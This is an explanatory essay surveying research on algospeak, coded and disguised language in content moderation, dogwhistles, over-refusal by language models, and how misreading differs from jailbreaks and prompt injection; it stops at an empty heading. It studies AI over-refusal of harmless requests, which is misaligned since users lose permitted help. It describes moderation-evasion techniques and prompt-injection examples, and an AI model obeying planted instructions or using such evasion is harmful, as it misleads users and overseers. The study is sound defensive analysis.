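Many people who use algospeak aren't breaking any rules. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry that words such as "lesbian" or "dead" will get a video removed, and who may write "le$bean" for "lesbian". TikTok's text-to-speech feature read that spelling aloud as "le dollar bean", and a video by a lesbian couple made the mistake popular, according to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). A reader who doesn't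 know this history is unlikely to understand "le dollar bean", so wording meant to get past software can also exclude people.

### The writer's trade-off

Everyone can read a false medical claim written in plain words, but moderation software may remove it. If the writer replaces every important word with a private code, the software finds nothing, but readers can't understand the claim either. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes this trade-off mathematically and defines "majority understandable modulation" as the amount of alteration beyond which most of the audience can no longer follow the message.

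They expect the audience to shrink along a logistic curve, which starts high, falls steeply in the middle and flattens out near zero:

share who understand = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, such as the number of words changed, and e is a constant of about 2.718. β is the amount of alteration at which half the audience still understands, because when d equals β, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and the share is 1/2. α sets how steeply the curve falls. If α is large, the share who understand drops from nearly everyone to hardly anyone within a narrow range around β.

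β depends on the audience as well as the text. A community that has used the same code words for years has a high β, because its members can read a heavily altered message. Newcomers have a low one.

A second curve of the same shape shows the chance that software detects the message. The writer does best with the amount of alteration that maximizes the share of readers who understand multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. That product can be large only if, as alteration increases, software stops detecting the message before readers stop understanding it.

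### Testing the threshold on language models

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false claims about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o identified the six words in each claim that most influenced its classification of the claim as misinformation. A researcher then altered these words step by step, starting with the most important, until about half the sentence had changed. Altering each claim at five levels with each of seven strategies, including misspellings, emojis and code words, produced 700 items.

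For each item, seven language models had to judge whether the statement contained misinformation (the detection task) and reconstruct the original words (the comprehension task).

GPT-4o mini missed half of the statements when about 2.7 words were replaced with code words. The fitted curve puts detection at about 93% with one code word, 74% with two and 39% with three. The paper's appendix gives the halfway point as 3.7 rather than 2.7 and doesn't explain the difference. Reconstruction fell below half much sooner, at about 0.85 code words. With one code word, GPT-4o mini reconstructed the original only 40% of the time.

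All seven models stopped understanding the code words before they stopped detecting the misinformation. A writer trying to evade moderation needs detection to fail first. By contrast, GPT-4o mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of misspelling, and it could usually reconstruct the words as well.

A model can flag a message without understanding its code word, because the rest of the sentence reveals the claim. One of the 20 claims is that a mask starves the brain of oxygen and kills the wearer. If a meaningless code word replaces "brain", it is still clear that the sentence is about masks causing a lack of oxygen and deaths.

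A model could also have scored perfectly by labelling every strange sentence as misinformation, because all 700 items came from false claims. The experiment would need true statements with the same alterations to rule this out. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models do flag "anomalous patterns". They cite the emoji results as reliable detection in six of the seven models, but detection in those six fell significantly as the number of emojis rose. The gap between the two thresholds for code words is better evidence for their suggestion.

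The comprehension scoring was also strict. A reconstruction had to be at least 95% similar to the original wording, so one that used a synonym would probably fail even if the model had understood the claim.

The biggest limitation is that the test used only language models in place of the human audience. Real readers could do better than the models because they may have seen a code word many times, or worse because a model has read far more of the internet than any of them. The test therefore shows how these models lose track of the meaning, but not when most people would.

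### Established terms are easier

An earlier study shows how much familiarity matters. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, asked GPT-4 to decode terms that other researchers had collected from news articles and social media in 2022. It decoded 54 of the 68 scored terms correctly (79.4%). When they gave it an example sentence for each of the 14 failures, it decoded 13 of those, raising the total to 98.5%.

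GPT-4's score here is higher than the 40% for a single invented code word, but the task was much easier. News coverage had already explained many of the terms, and GPT-4's training text may have included it. The prompts also named the kind of alteration, for example by telling the model to consider what a phrase sounded like. Fillies and Paschke had revised these prompts until they worked for more than half the terms of each kind, and then reported scores on the same terms. The result shows that GPT-4 could decode well-known algospeak with help, but not how it would have handled newly coined terms.

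Fillies and Paschke left out one emoji because GPT-4 refused to answer. They take the refusal as a sign that the model had recognised its meaning. A moderation system built on such a model would need to handle refusals, because the posts most likely to cause them are often the ones that most need a decision.

### Dogwhistles

Some coded language is meant to get past people as well as software. A dogwhistle has an innocent meaning for most of the audience and a second, often hateful, meaning for a small group, so speakers can always insist they meant the innocent one. The main example in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) is "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites use to mean "Jewish".

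Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 dogwhistles and prompted GPT-3, already an old model by then, to explain what they meant. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined dogwhistles nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt included both a definition and the word "secretly". For 80.3% of the dogwhistles, at least one of the 12 prompts produced the hidden meaning. GPT-3 had therefore learned many meanings that it didn't give when prompted neutrally, much as other models had learned the slang sense of "ace" but gave the everyday one.

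A moderation system can't assume that a coded word always carries its hidden meaning. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which some people use to call liberals weak and everyone else uses for a food. Flagging every use of the word would flag recipes too, but ignoring it would let the insults through. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity, gave hateful sentences much lower scores when the name of a group was replaced with a dogwhistle.

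### The language of two extremist forums

In *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), De Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) tested in-group language on a larger scale. They collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Experts on each group then judged, for 3,050 words per forum, whether using the word would suggest that the writer belonged to the group.

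Seven models made the same judgement. The best was Llama 3.3 70B, with an F1 score of 64.4% on Stormfront and 80.0% on Incels. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the real in-group words that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it answers "yes" only once and is right, its precision is 100%, but its recall and F1 are close to zero.

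The experts accepted 1,401 of the 3,050 words for Incels but only 399 for Stormfront, so a program that answered "yes" to every word would score about 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront. Compared with these baselines, Llama's 64.4% is the more impressive result, and the two scores don't show that the model knew the language of Incels better.

Many Incels words are also easy to recognise because the forum reuses the same parts, such as the "-cel" in "tallcel" (a tall incel). Removing the words built from seven such parts lowered the best score on Incels to 71.0%, partly because in-group words made up a smaller share of those that remained.

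De Kock and colleagues then asked Llama 3.3 70B to define words that the experts had confirmed. On Incels, it defined 44.7% correctly when the prompt only explained what in-group language is, and 90.3% when a second prompt included ten posts containing the word. The second prompt also named the forum, described its ideology and gave examples of in-group words, so the improvement can't be attributed to the posts alone. The posts clearly helped, however, because the definitions were much worse when the same instructions came without them.

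On Stormfront, the model reached 73.5% with ten posts, and most of the improvement came from the first post. De Kock and colleagues suspect this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. Ten posts may all use an acronym without explaining it, whereas a new word for a type of person soon becomes clear from what posters say about such people.

More examples also caused some errors. In the first task, they made the models more likely to answer "yes", which raised recall and lowered precision. In the second, the ten posts for "apache", which refers to a transphobic meme, all happened to be about real helicopters.

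Mistakes like this can hide an emergency. Llama 3.3 translated one post from Incels as a description of a film in which average people form romantic relationships. It mistranslated "roping", which means suicide, as romance. The translation is fluent, and nothing in it would lead a moderator to look at the original.

### Filtering toxic text out of training

De Kock and colleagues suggest that one reason models struggle with such forums is that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data to stop models learning to produce it. A model that has rarely seen extremist writing is then less able to recognise it. The same filtering can also leave models with less text by and about queer communities, because filters often mistake these communities' words for abuse.

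The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, which would require comparing two models that differ only in the filter. It did test a remedy called domain adaptation, which continues a model's training on text from the field where it will be used. The researchers first trained XLM-T, a small model for classifying text, to fill in missing words in about nine million posts from each forum. They then trained it on labelled texts, mostly jihadist and far-right, to judge how radical a text was and how urgently it required intervention.

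In the best cases, adaptation raised the model's average F1 by 5.2 points for the first judgement and 4.4 for the second. Posts from Incels helped even though few of the labelled texts came from that ideology, but adaptation to Stormfront alone slightly lowered one score, from 64.6 to 63.8. The gains don't prove that filtering caused the problem, because text from a particular field usually helps a model in that field whether or not its original training data was filtered.

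Training a model on text that helps it recognise abuse may also make it better at writing abuse. De Kock and colleagues propose using separate models for moderation, which would not need to interact with the public.

### Cybercriminals' chats

People reading an unfamiliar group's messages may need even more help than a model does. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult messages from cybercrime-related servers on Discord, a chat platform. Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before and after it. In a third step, the students could read the channel's full history, search the web and consult a language model. Two open models from OpenAI did the first two steps.

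The table shows how many of the 100 interpretations matched the reference answer:

| Reader | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, average | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | Not tested |

With the same 40 messages to go on, the larger model understood about eleven times as many messages as the students. That doesn't make it better than people in general, because the students were outsiders who worked in Japanese, and someone from the servers would presumably have understood nearly everything. But a newly hired moderator may start out much closer to the students than to the insiders.

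The students' 62.7 should be treated with caution because the same three students agreed on the reference answers after the final step, and a security expert then reviewed them. The students' own interpretations were therefore bound to resemble the reference answers. They had also consulted a language model, which may have made the reference answers more like a model's interpretations.

The models did worst when a coded phrase also made sense literally. One model took a coded reference to child sexual abuse material for an ordinary remark about food. They also misread local abbreviations. In "How much djs left?", "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store, but the model guessed it had something to do with discounts. Disguised spelling caused less trouble, as it had for GPT-4o mini.

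The students were almost as confident in their wrong interpretations as in their correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 78.5 for interpretations that matched the reference and 75.8 for those that did not capture its meaning. A system that sent only low-confidence cases to a second reviewer would have missed most of these mistakes.

Okatsu and colleagues used open models to avoid sending sensitive messages to an outside company. That choice is common in this field, so published scores often come from models well behind the best available.

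### Two million messages from children's games

Roblox, a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children, replaces suspect chat text with hash signs. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined what remained visible. Their team recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and used software to turn the video into text, collecting 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, about 4.3%.

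The team couldn't read two million messages, so they split them into blocks of 50 and had GPT-OSS-120B flag the unsafe blocks. They first tested the model on 2,000 blocks they had labelled by hand. About 69% of the blocks it flagged were safe (31.39% precision), and it missed about 29% of the unsafe ones (71.43% recall), for an F1 of about 44%.

The false alarms mattered little in this study because people read the flagged blocks before drawing conclusions. If the same model had been moderating a live chat, it would have silenced many more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Even among blocks it labelled "absolutely unsafe", reviewers rejected 118 of the 440 verdicts they checked. For sexual content, they rejected 41 of 80.

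The reviewers still found a lot of harmful content that Roblox's filter had let through, including grooming, racist abuse and threats. Much of it was hard to see in any single message. One conversation moved gradually from "I want to see you" to a request for an address and a wish to meet that day. Roblox masked one line. To catch this exchange, a filter that judges each line separately would have to treat "what address" as dangerous, although players might also ask that about a house in the game.

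Kaushik and Hasan also followed 94 users, chosen because Roblox had repeatedly masked their messages. Many reworded the message and tried again, using the mask as feedback on what the filter would accept. Because of how these users were chosen, their behaviour is weak evidence of how the average player behaves. The paper doesn't measure how often a second attempt succeeded.

Some of the coded swearing in the study may not be code. Several examples consist of a letter followed by "4", and the team notes that its transcription software often misread hash signs as "4". Players may have typed a hash sign, or Roblox may have masked part of the word.

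The audit can't show what share of harmful messages Roblox's filter catches. It also can't show how many harmless messages the filter masks, because nobody outside the company can see the text behind the hash signs. When one player tried to give a first name, the filter masked it, which may have protected a child or only interrupted a game. The filter's accuracy matters outside research too, since Roblox faces lawsuits over child safety in Kentucky and Los Angeles County, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*.

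### What false alarms cost

More recent models are better at spotting coded language, but fewer misses still come with more false alarms. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2026 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of the posts correctly with a simple prompt and 84.3% when given a detailed description of the ways people encode meaning. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82.2% to 83.2%, and DeepSeek V4 from 79.8% to 82.8%.

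The paper's averages imply that the description raised the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 found from about 60% to 77%, and the share of ordinary posts that it wrongly flagged from about 7% to 10%. When the model had to mark the coded expression itself, its recall rose from 48.3% to 62.3% and its precision fell from 79.1% to 70.7%.

When coded posts are rare, a false alarm rate of 10% can make most flags wrong. If 100 of 10,000 posts contained coded language, GPT-5.4 would, at these rates, find 77 of them and also flag nearly 1,000 of the other 9,900, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The real share could be lower, because the researchers deliberately included posts with suspicious-looking words, and ordinary posts should be easier to clear.

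Models also differ in which kind of mistake they tend to make. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a test on Chinese online reviews, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but had lower precision, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B had the highest precision. F1 alone would not show a platform which model was more likely to flag an innocent reviewer.

Coded language isn't necessarily harmful, so a flag that correctly identifies it may still be a false alarm. For example, a platform that removes a post for containing "le$bean" punishes someone for trying to avoid wrongful moderation. But missing harmful coded language can seriously hurt people, as the Roblox chats show. Mehta and Giunchiglia's study of young people's slang also found that models and adult moderators overlooked most of the harm hidden behind jokes.

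False alarms also lead people whose posts are never flagged to avoid words that might cause trouble. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured this in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. They came from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also publish on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The narrator says the sensitive word aloud, but the caption replaces some of its characters with Latin letters.

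About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one such alteration. Creators altered 5.51% of the words related to killing and 4.25% of those related to poison and drugs. They also altered words such as "most" and "first", because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims. The true rates must be higher, since the study counted only replacements with Latin letters.

Nobody outside the platforms knows which words their software blocks, so Zhao relied on two commercial tools that creators use to check their text. In a sample of the captions, creators had altered 171 words. At least one tool flagged 61 of these (35.7%), and neither flagged the other 110. The tools raised about 4,000 flags in total, mostly for words that creators had not altered. The tools, the creators or both may be wrong about what platforms block.

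The alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower overall in videos that contained a paid advertisement, and 3.11 points lower for the most frequently altered words. Zhao describes the second figure as an increase, but the statistical results show a decrease. Zhao had expected a higher rate in these videos because creators had more to lose and would be more careful. Only 498 videos contained such advertisements, so a few channels could have shaped the result.

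A Douyin vice-president has said the restrictions on wording apply only to online selling, and that the circulating lists of banned words are rumours. Zhao argues that creators keep altering their captions because they don't trust such assurances. Viewers who can't hear the narration then have to decode words that the platform may never have restricted.

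## How misunderstanding differs from jailbreaks and prompt injection

Misunderstandings, jailbreaks and prompt injections have different causes and need different remedies, though people sometimes use the last two terms for any odd wording that leads to a bad answer. A moderation system that overlooks a code word has failed to understand the message. The other two failures can happen even when a model understands the message. In a jailbreak, someone gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model wrongly follows untrusted text as an instruction.

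The main difference is that misunderstanding occurs when a model misses the meaning of an obscure phrase, while a jailbreak or prompt injection usually works only if the model understands the text. A model can't grant a request or follow an instruction that it hasn't understood.

### Five harmless cases

- **Misread slang.** A user writes, "My landlord kept the deposit and I crashed out. What now?" The model takes "crashed out" to mean "fell asleep" and suggests an earlier bedtime.
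- **Disguised post.** A film forum runs software that hides spoilers. A member writes "the g4rdener did it", and the software leaves the post visible.
- **Request wrongly granted.** A company has trained its maths tutor to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil talks it into solving the whole problem.
- **Planted instruction.** A user asks a model to summarise a soup recipe. The web page tells AI systems to call it the best soup in the country, and the summary does so.
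- **Harmless request refused.** A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model replies that it can't help with killing.

Four questions separate them:

| Case | Who wrote the text? | What do they want? | Which part fails? | What would fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread slang | The user | Advice | Comprehension | The right meaning of "crashed out" |
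| Disguised post | A forum member | People to read it and software to miss it | The spoiler filter | A filter that can read altered spellings |
| Request wrongly granted | The pupil | A full solution | The refusal | Better refusal training, or a check on the tutor's answers |
| Planted instruction | The web page's author | Free advertising | The separation of instructions from material to summarise | Limits on what text from a web page can make the model do |
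| Harmless request refused | The programmer | To stop a program | The decision to refuse | Training on harmless requests that sound dangerous |

A reader fails to understand both the landlord message and the forum member's spoiler, but only the forum member intends this. Better comprehension would help in both cases, but not with the maths tutor, which had already interpreted the pupil's request correctly.

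### Three sets of definitions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection exploits the fact that untrusted text is joined to a prompt from someone more trusted, such as an app's designer. In a direct injection, the user types the untrusted text. In an indirect one, the attacker controls something else the model reads, such as a web page.

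The taxonomy's index lists evasion only under predictive AI, which includes software that sorts inputs into categories. The glossary has no entry for evasion, and its nearest term is "adversarial example", an input modified to make a model misclassify it or misbehave. The disguised spoiler fits this definition well if the forum's filter is an ordinary classifier. It is harder to place if the filter is a language model, because the index doesn't list evasion under generative AI. For the same reason, it is hard to place an exam question that a teacher has padded with invisible characters to stop chatbots from reading it.

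The taxonomy does not cover the misread landlord message, because Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave out flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an attacker.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, defines prompt injection much more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies the term when user prompts change a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". Under this definition, jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection, and both direct and indirect injections can be accidental.

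Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In a March 2024 post, part of his series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), he defines jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat a model's built-in safety filters. Prompt injection attacks an application built on a model, and it requires someone to join trusted and untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which untrusted input ends up inside trusted database commands.

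### Where the definitions conflict

When the pupil talks the maths tutor into solving the problem, Willison would call it a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because the company trained the rule against doing so into the model. It is also a jailbreak under NIST's glossary, while OWASP classes it as both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

Suppose the company had instead written the rule into a system prompt, the instructions an app places before the user's message. The pupil types the same words, but the app now joins them to a trusted prompt, so they also meet Willison's test for prompt injection. He accepts this overlap, since many chat apps keep some of their safety rules in a system prompt. The right label can therefore depend on where the company stored its rule, which the pupil can't see.

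NIST's documents don't fully separate jailbreaks from prompt injection either. The glossary gives enabling misuse as a typical purpose of a jailbreak, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse.

The definitions also differ on whether injection can be accidental. NIST and Willison both define it as an attack, while OWASP includes cases where nobody meant any harm. In one of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job description to help it spot applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know this asks a model to improve a CV for the job, and the instruction takes effect. OWASP calls this unintentional, which is true of the applicant, but the company wrote the instruction on purpose and got the result it wanted. Saying who wrote the text and why therefore describes the case better than the label does.

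Willison uses the term "prompt injection" more loosely than he defines it. Another developer asked a question-answering tool about the meaning of life, and the tool retrieved a passage from the documentation for Willison's software. The passage contained a sample instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil, which affected the answer. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection, although nobody had attacked the tool.

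OWASP's definition, read literally, covers even the landlord message, since the user's prompt led to an answer that nobody intended. OWASP probably doesn't mean this, because it lists misinformation as a separate risk. But anyone who sorted incident reports by the definition alone could file ordinary misreadings as prompt injections.

Willison's distinction is the most useful of the three for choosing a remedy. He points out that a filter trained on known jailbreaks may miss an email that asks an AI assistant to forward sales figures to a stranger. The email doesn't sound dangerous, and is a problem only because it was written by someone who shouldn't be giving the assistant instructions.

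In August 2026, OWASP replaced its 2025 list of the top ten LLM risks, and it still ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking is based mainly on a vote among practitioners, but OWASP also checked it against 7,714 recorded incidents. Security company Invicti's summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote.

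OWASP attributes the low count for injection to good defences. That may be right, but a low count could also mean that few people tried, or that public databases miss most cases. The misinformation figure doesn't show how often models misread people, because that category also includes invented facts.

### Refusing because the words sound dangerous

Refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process is an example of over-refusal. The best-known test for it is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe prompts. *XSTest* attributes this to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words.

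Over-refusal can look like misunderstanding. One Llama 2 setup in the test readily explained how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball. Another, which refused too much in general, replied that such questions were "not meaningful". This was probably a refusal in different words, since the first setup answered the same questions, but someone marking the reply might conclude that the model couldn't understand the phrase.

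*Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts harmless prompts that sound dangerous into 18 types. They include words with both a dangerous and a harmless meaning, violent idioms, and dangerous verbs with harmless targets, such as "killing" a computer program. Refusals within one type can have different causes. If a model refuses to explain how to "kill it" at an audition, it may have read the idiom literally, or it may have interpreted it correctly as performing very well and refused anyway. As with nested logic, asking the model to restate the request before answering would distinguish these two causes.

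In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much a single word affects refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no dangerous associations. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

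Some of the refused requests would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the researchers also replaced words that shouldn't affect refusals. Those replacements changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, so most of the larger drops in refusals must come from the choice of word.

They also tested the reverse by adding words to harmless requests. For Qwen3.5-4B, they picked the ten words out of 71,583 that pushed the model most strongly towards refusal, and put each at the end of 20 requests that the model almost never refused. Refusals rose 37.2 points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request, so this kind of over-refusal does involve a misreading.

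Those ten words are an extreme sample, mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. When the researchers added "bomb" to requests of this kind, it had a stronger effect than only 70% of the words they tested, compared with 97% when they added it to requests that the model already tended to refuse. A list of dangerous-sounding words therefore can't fully predict what a model will refuse. The models were also fairly small, so the results don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 refuses a harmless request.

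A model may refuse a request because of words that sound harmless. For example, a model trained to refuse "Write a fake doctor's note for my school" might learn to refuse requests for any note to a school. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looks for such cases by using a language model to remove the harmful part of a request, which here would leave something like "Write a note for my school." If GPT-4o answers the remaining request, the researchers treat it as a possible trigger.

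### Why better comprehension is not enough

A model needs to understand a request to respond well to it. It can't refuse something harmful that it has mistaken for a joke, and it may refuse something harmless if it takes an idiom literally. Better comprehension should reduce both errors. But a model that understands a request still has to decide whether to help, and training can improve its comprehension without improving that decision. Unusual wording can also weaken refusals.

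Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can identify a stray word in a request and still be more likely to refuse because of it. They inserted an unrelated dangerous-sounding word into 321 requests and then asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat, to name the word that somebody had put there by accident. In requests where the model could name the word more than 90% of the time, the word still raised the refusal rate by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position. The increase was about the same across all 321 requests, at 18 to 32 points.

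Being able to spot the stray word therefore didn't protect the model from its effect. However, the separate chat told the model that there was a stray word to find, so the experiment doesn't show that the model noticed the word while it was answering. The experiment also used harmful requests, so refusing them wasn't a mistake, even though an irrelevant word caused the extra refusals.

Resisting a planted instruction takes another ability, keeping track of who is speaking. A person asked to summarize a recipe that says "call this the best soup in the country" understands the line and ignores it, because the recipe's author isn't the one who asked for the summary. A language model receives the user's request and the recipe as one sequence of tokens. Apps can mark where the recipe begins and ends, but Willison showed in 2023 that text inside such markers could still control a model's answer.

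In a later post, Willison describes research in which models were much more likely to treat one version of a text as instructions than another, even though both versions mean the same to a person. If this is right, a model can understand a sentence and still be wrong about whether it has to obey it.

Better comprehension can make injections more likely to succeed. In March 2024, Willison discussed a test that hid the harmless question "Which river runs through London?" in a longer text. The model had a different main task, and it failed if "Thames" appeared in its output. All the models did badly, and stronger ones such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse, probably because they were better at noticing and answering the question.

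Those models are now old, and developers have since trained models to ignore planted instructions, so the result doesn't mean that today's strongest models are the easiest to fool. The flaw in the scoring still matters, because a model would pass whether it resisted the planted question or never noticed it. A model would also fail if it did its main task, left the question unanswered and warned the user that the text contained a planted question about the Thames.

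### What a combined score can hide

The same flaw affects tests of refusal that use slang or disguised spelling. Imagine that 100 pupils ask the maths tutor for full solutions, all in heavy slang. An older model understands few of them and gives the rest irrelevant answers. A newer model understands most of them:

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understood and refused | 20 | 60 |
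| Understood and granted | 20 | 30 |
| Misunderstood | 60 | 10 |

The older model scores better on the share of pupils who didn't get a solution (80% to 70%), but the newer one scores better on the share of requests refused (60% to 20%). Among the requests that each model understood, the newer one refused 67% and the older one 50%.

The first score correctly shows that the older tutor gave away fewer solutions, but it is misleading because this happened mainly through misunderstanding the pupils. The older tutor would be just as confused by a pupil who wanted a hint.

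*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) partly avoids this problem by scoring refusal and harm separately, because a response can neither refuse nor comply. It also reports refusal rates separately for the safe and unsafe prompts in *XSTest*. With a single accuracy score, a model that refused all 450 prompts would get 44% and one that refused none would get 56%, though neither would have distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones. Even separate scores don't show whether a model understood the prompt, so a tester would need to add a comprehension question.

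Scores for comprehension and for resistance to attacks also mean different things. People who use slang aren't searching for phrases that a model gets wrong, so a fixed set of typical sentences gives a fair idea of how often it will fail. An attacker can keep trying until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025, as described by Willison). For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attackers who could adapt to the defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

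Understanding 99% of slang messages is an excellent result for a model, but an email assistant that resists 99% of planted instructions may still be unsafe, because one success can be enough to leak private data. One of the main remedies for injection therefore doesn't depend on how well the model reads. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison endorses the principle that once an AI agent has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. Under that rule, the recipe page could still get the model to praise its soup in a summary, but it couldn't make the model send an email.

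## What helps: cleaning the text, supplying definitions and training on noise

Limits on what an AI agent may do can contain a prompt injection, but they won't help a model read an unusual message. The right remedy for a misreading depends on its cause:

| What went wrong | Example | What could repair it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lost the word | "t1r3d" | Cleaning the text, asking for a rewrite first, training on noisy text, or a model that reads single characters |
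| The model doesn't know the meaning | "Doing a Martin" | A definition or example sentences |
| The model chose the wrong meaning | "I crashed out" | More context, or a question to the writer |

A remedy helps little if it addresses the wrong cause. Correcting the spelling won't show who Martin is, and a dictionary entry for "crash out" won't establish which sense the writer meant.

### What Unicode normalization changes

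Unicode is the standard that gives every character a numeric code. It sometimes offers two ways to write the same thing. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalization rewrites text so that such variants become identical. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four versions:

- NFD splits "é" into a letter and an accent.
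- NFC splits it and then joins it up again.
- NFKD splits it and also replaces variants such as full-width letters, the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, with ordinary ones.
- NFKC makes the same replacements as NFKD and then joins letters and accents.

Suppose someone types "close" with a full-width "ｃ", a Cyrillic "о" and an invisible variation selector after the "s", shown here as "▯". Each row below starts from the result of the row before:

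| Step | Result | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As typed | ｃlоs▯e | |
| NFC | ｃlоs▯e | Nothing |
| NFKC | clоs▯e | The full-width "ｃ" became an ordinary "c" |
| Remove invisible characters | clоse | The variation selector is gone |
| Replace look-alikes | close | The Cyrillic "о" became a Latin "o" |

NFKC repairs only one of the three disguises. It keeps the Cyrillic "о" because that is a different letter from the Latin "o", and it leaves the variation selector in place. The Unicode Standard's NFKC_Casefold operation removes such characters, but it also removes the difference between capitals and small letters. It is meant for comparing identifiers, such as usernames, not for tidying prose.

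The last step comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), which describes how to compute a "skeleton" of a text. The procedure splits off accents, deletes invisible characters and swaps each remaining character for a standard look-alike. If two strings have the same skeleton, a person could confuse them, as with "paypal" and a copy containing a Cyrillic "а". According to the standard, the skeleton is only for comparing strings and is not suitable for display.

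The four normalization forms don't undo leetspeak, because they don't change plain English letters or digits. The skeleton does change the "1" in "t1r3d", but to an "l" instead of an "i".

### How cleaning damages good text

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text. The W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the web, shows that doing so turns "8½" into "81/2". Superscripts also become ordinary digits, so "10⁶" becomes "106". A model can then get a sum wrong even though it reads the cleaned text correctly.

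Removing invisible characters can change words. In Persian, the words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by an invisible character that stops two letters from joining, according to the W3C draft. If a cleaning program deletes it, "bodies" becomes "alone". Deleting invisible characters can also split emojis. A family emoji can consist of a man, a woman and a child linked by invisible joiners, and without them it becomes three separate people. Normalization alone leaves these joiners in place.

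Replacing look-alikes is the riskiest step for anyone who writes in Cyrillic. The Russian word "сор" (litter) would become the English word "cop". A program could reduce this risk by replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets. Unicode's security standard describes how to detect them. This rule would correct "clоse", which contains a Cyrillic "о", and leave "сор" unchanged, but it would miss "ѕсоре", a copy of "scope" made entirely of Cyrillic letters.

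Spelling correction is risky for slang. A corrector that doesn't know "unalive" might change it to "alive", which reverses the meaning, and one that changed "le$bean" to "lesbian" would lose the joke. Keeping the original alongside the corrected text avoids most of this damage. A moderation system can search the corrected text for disguised words, and a chatbot can receive both versions.

### Training on noisy text

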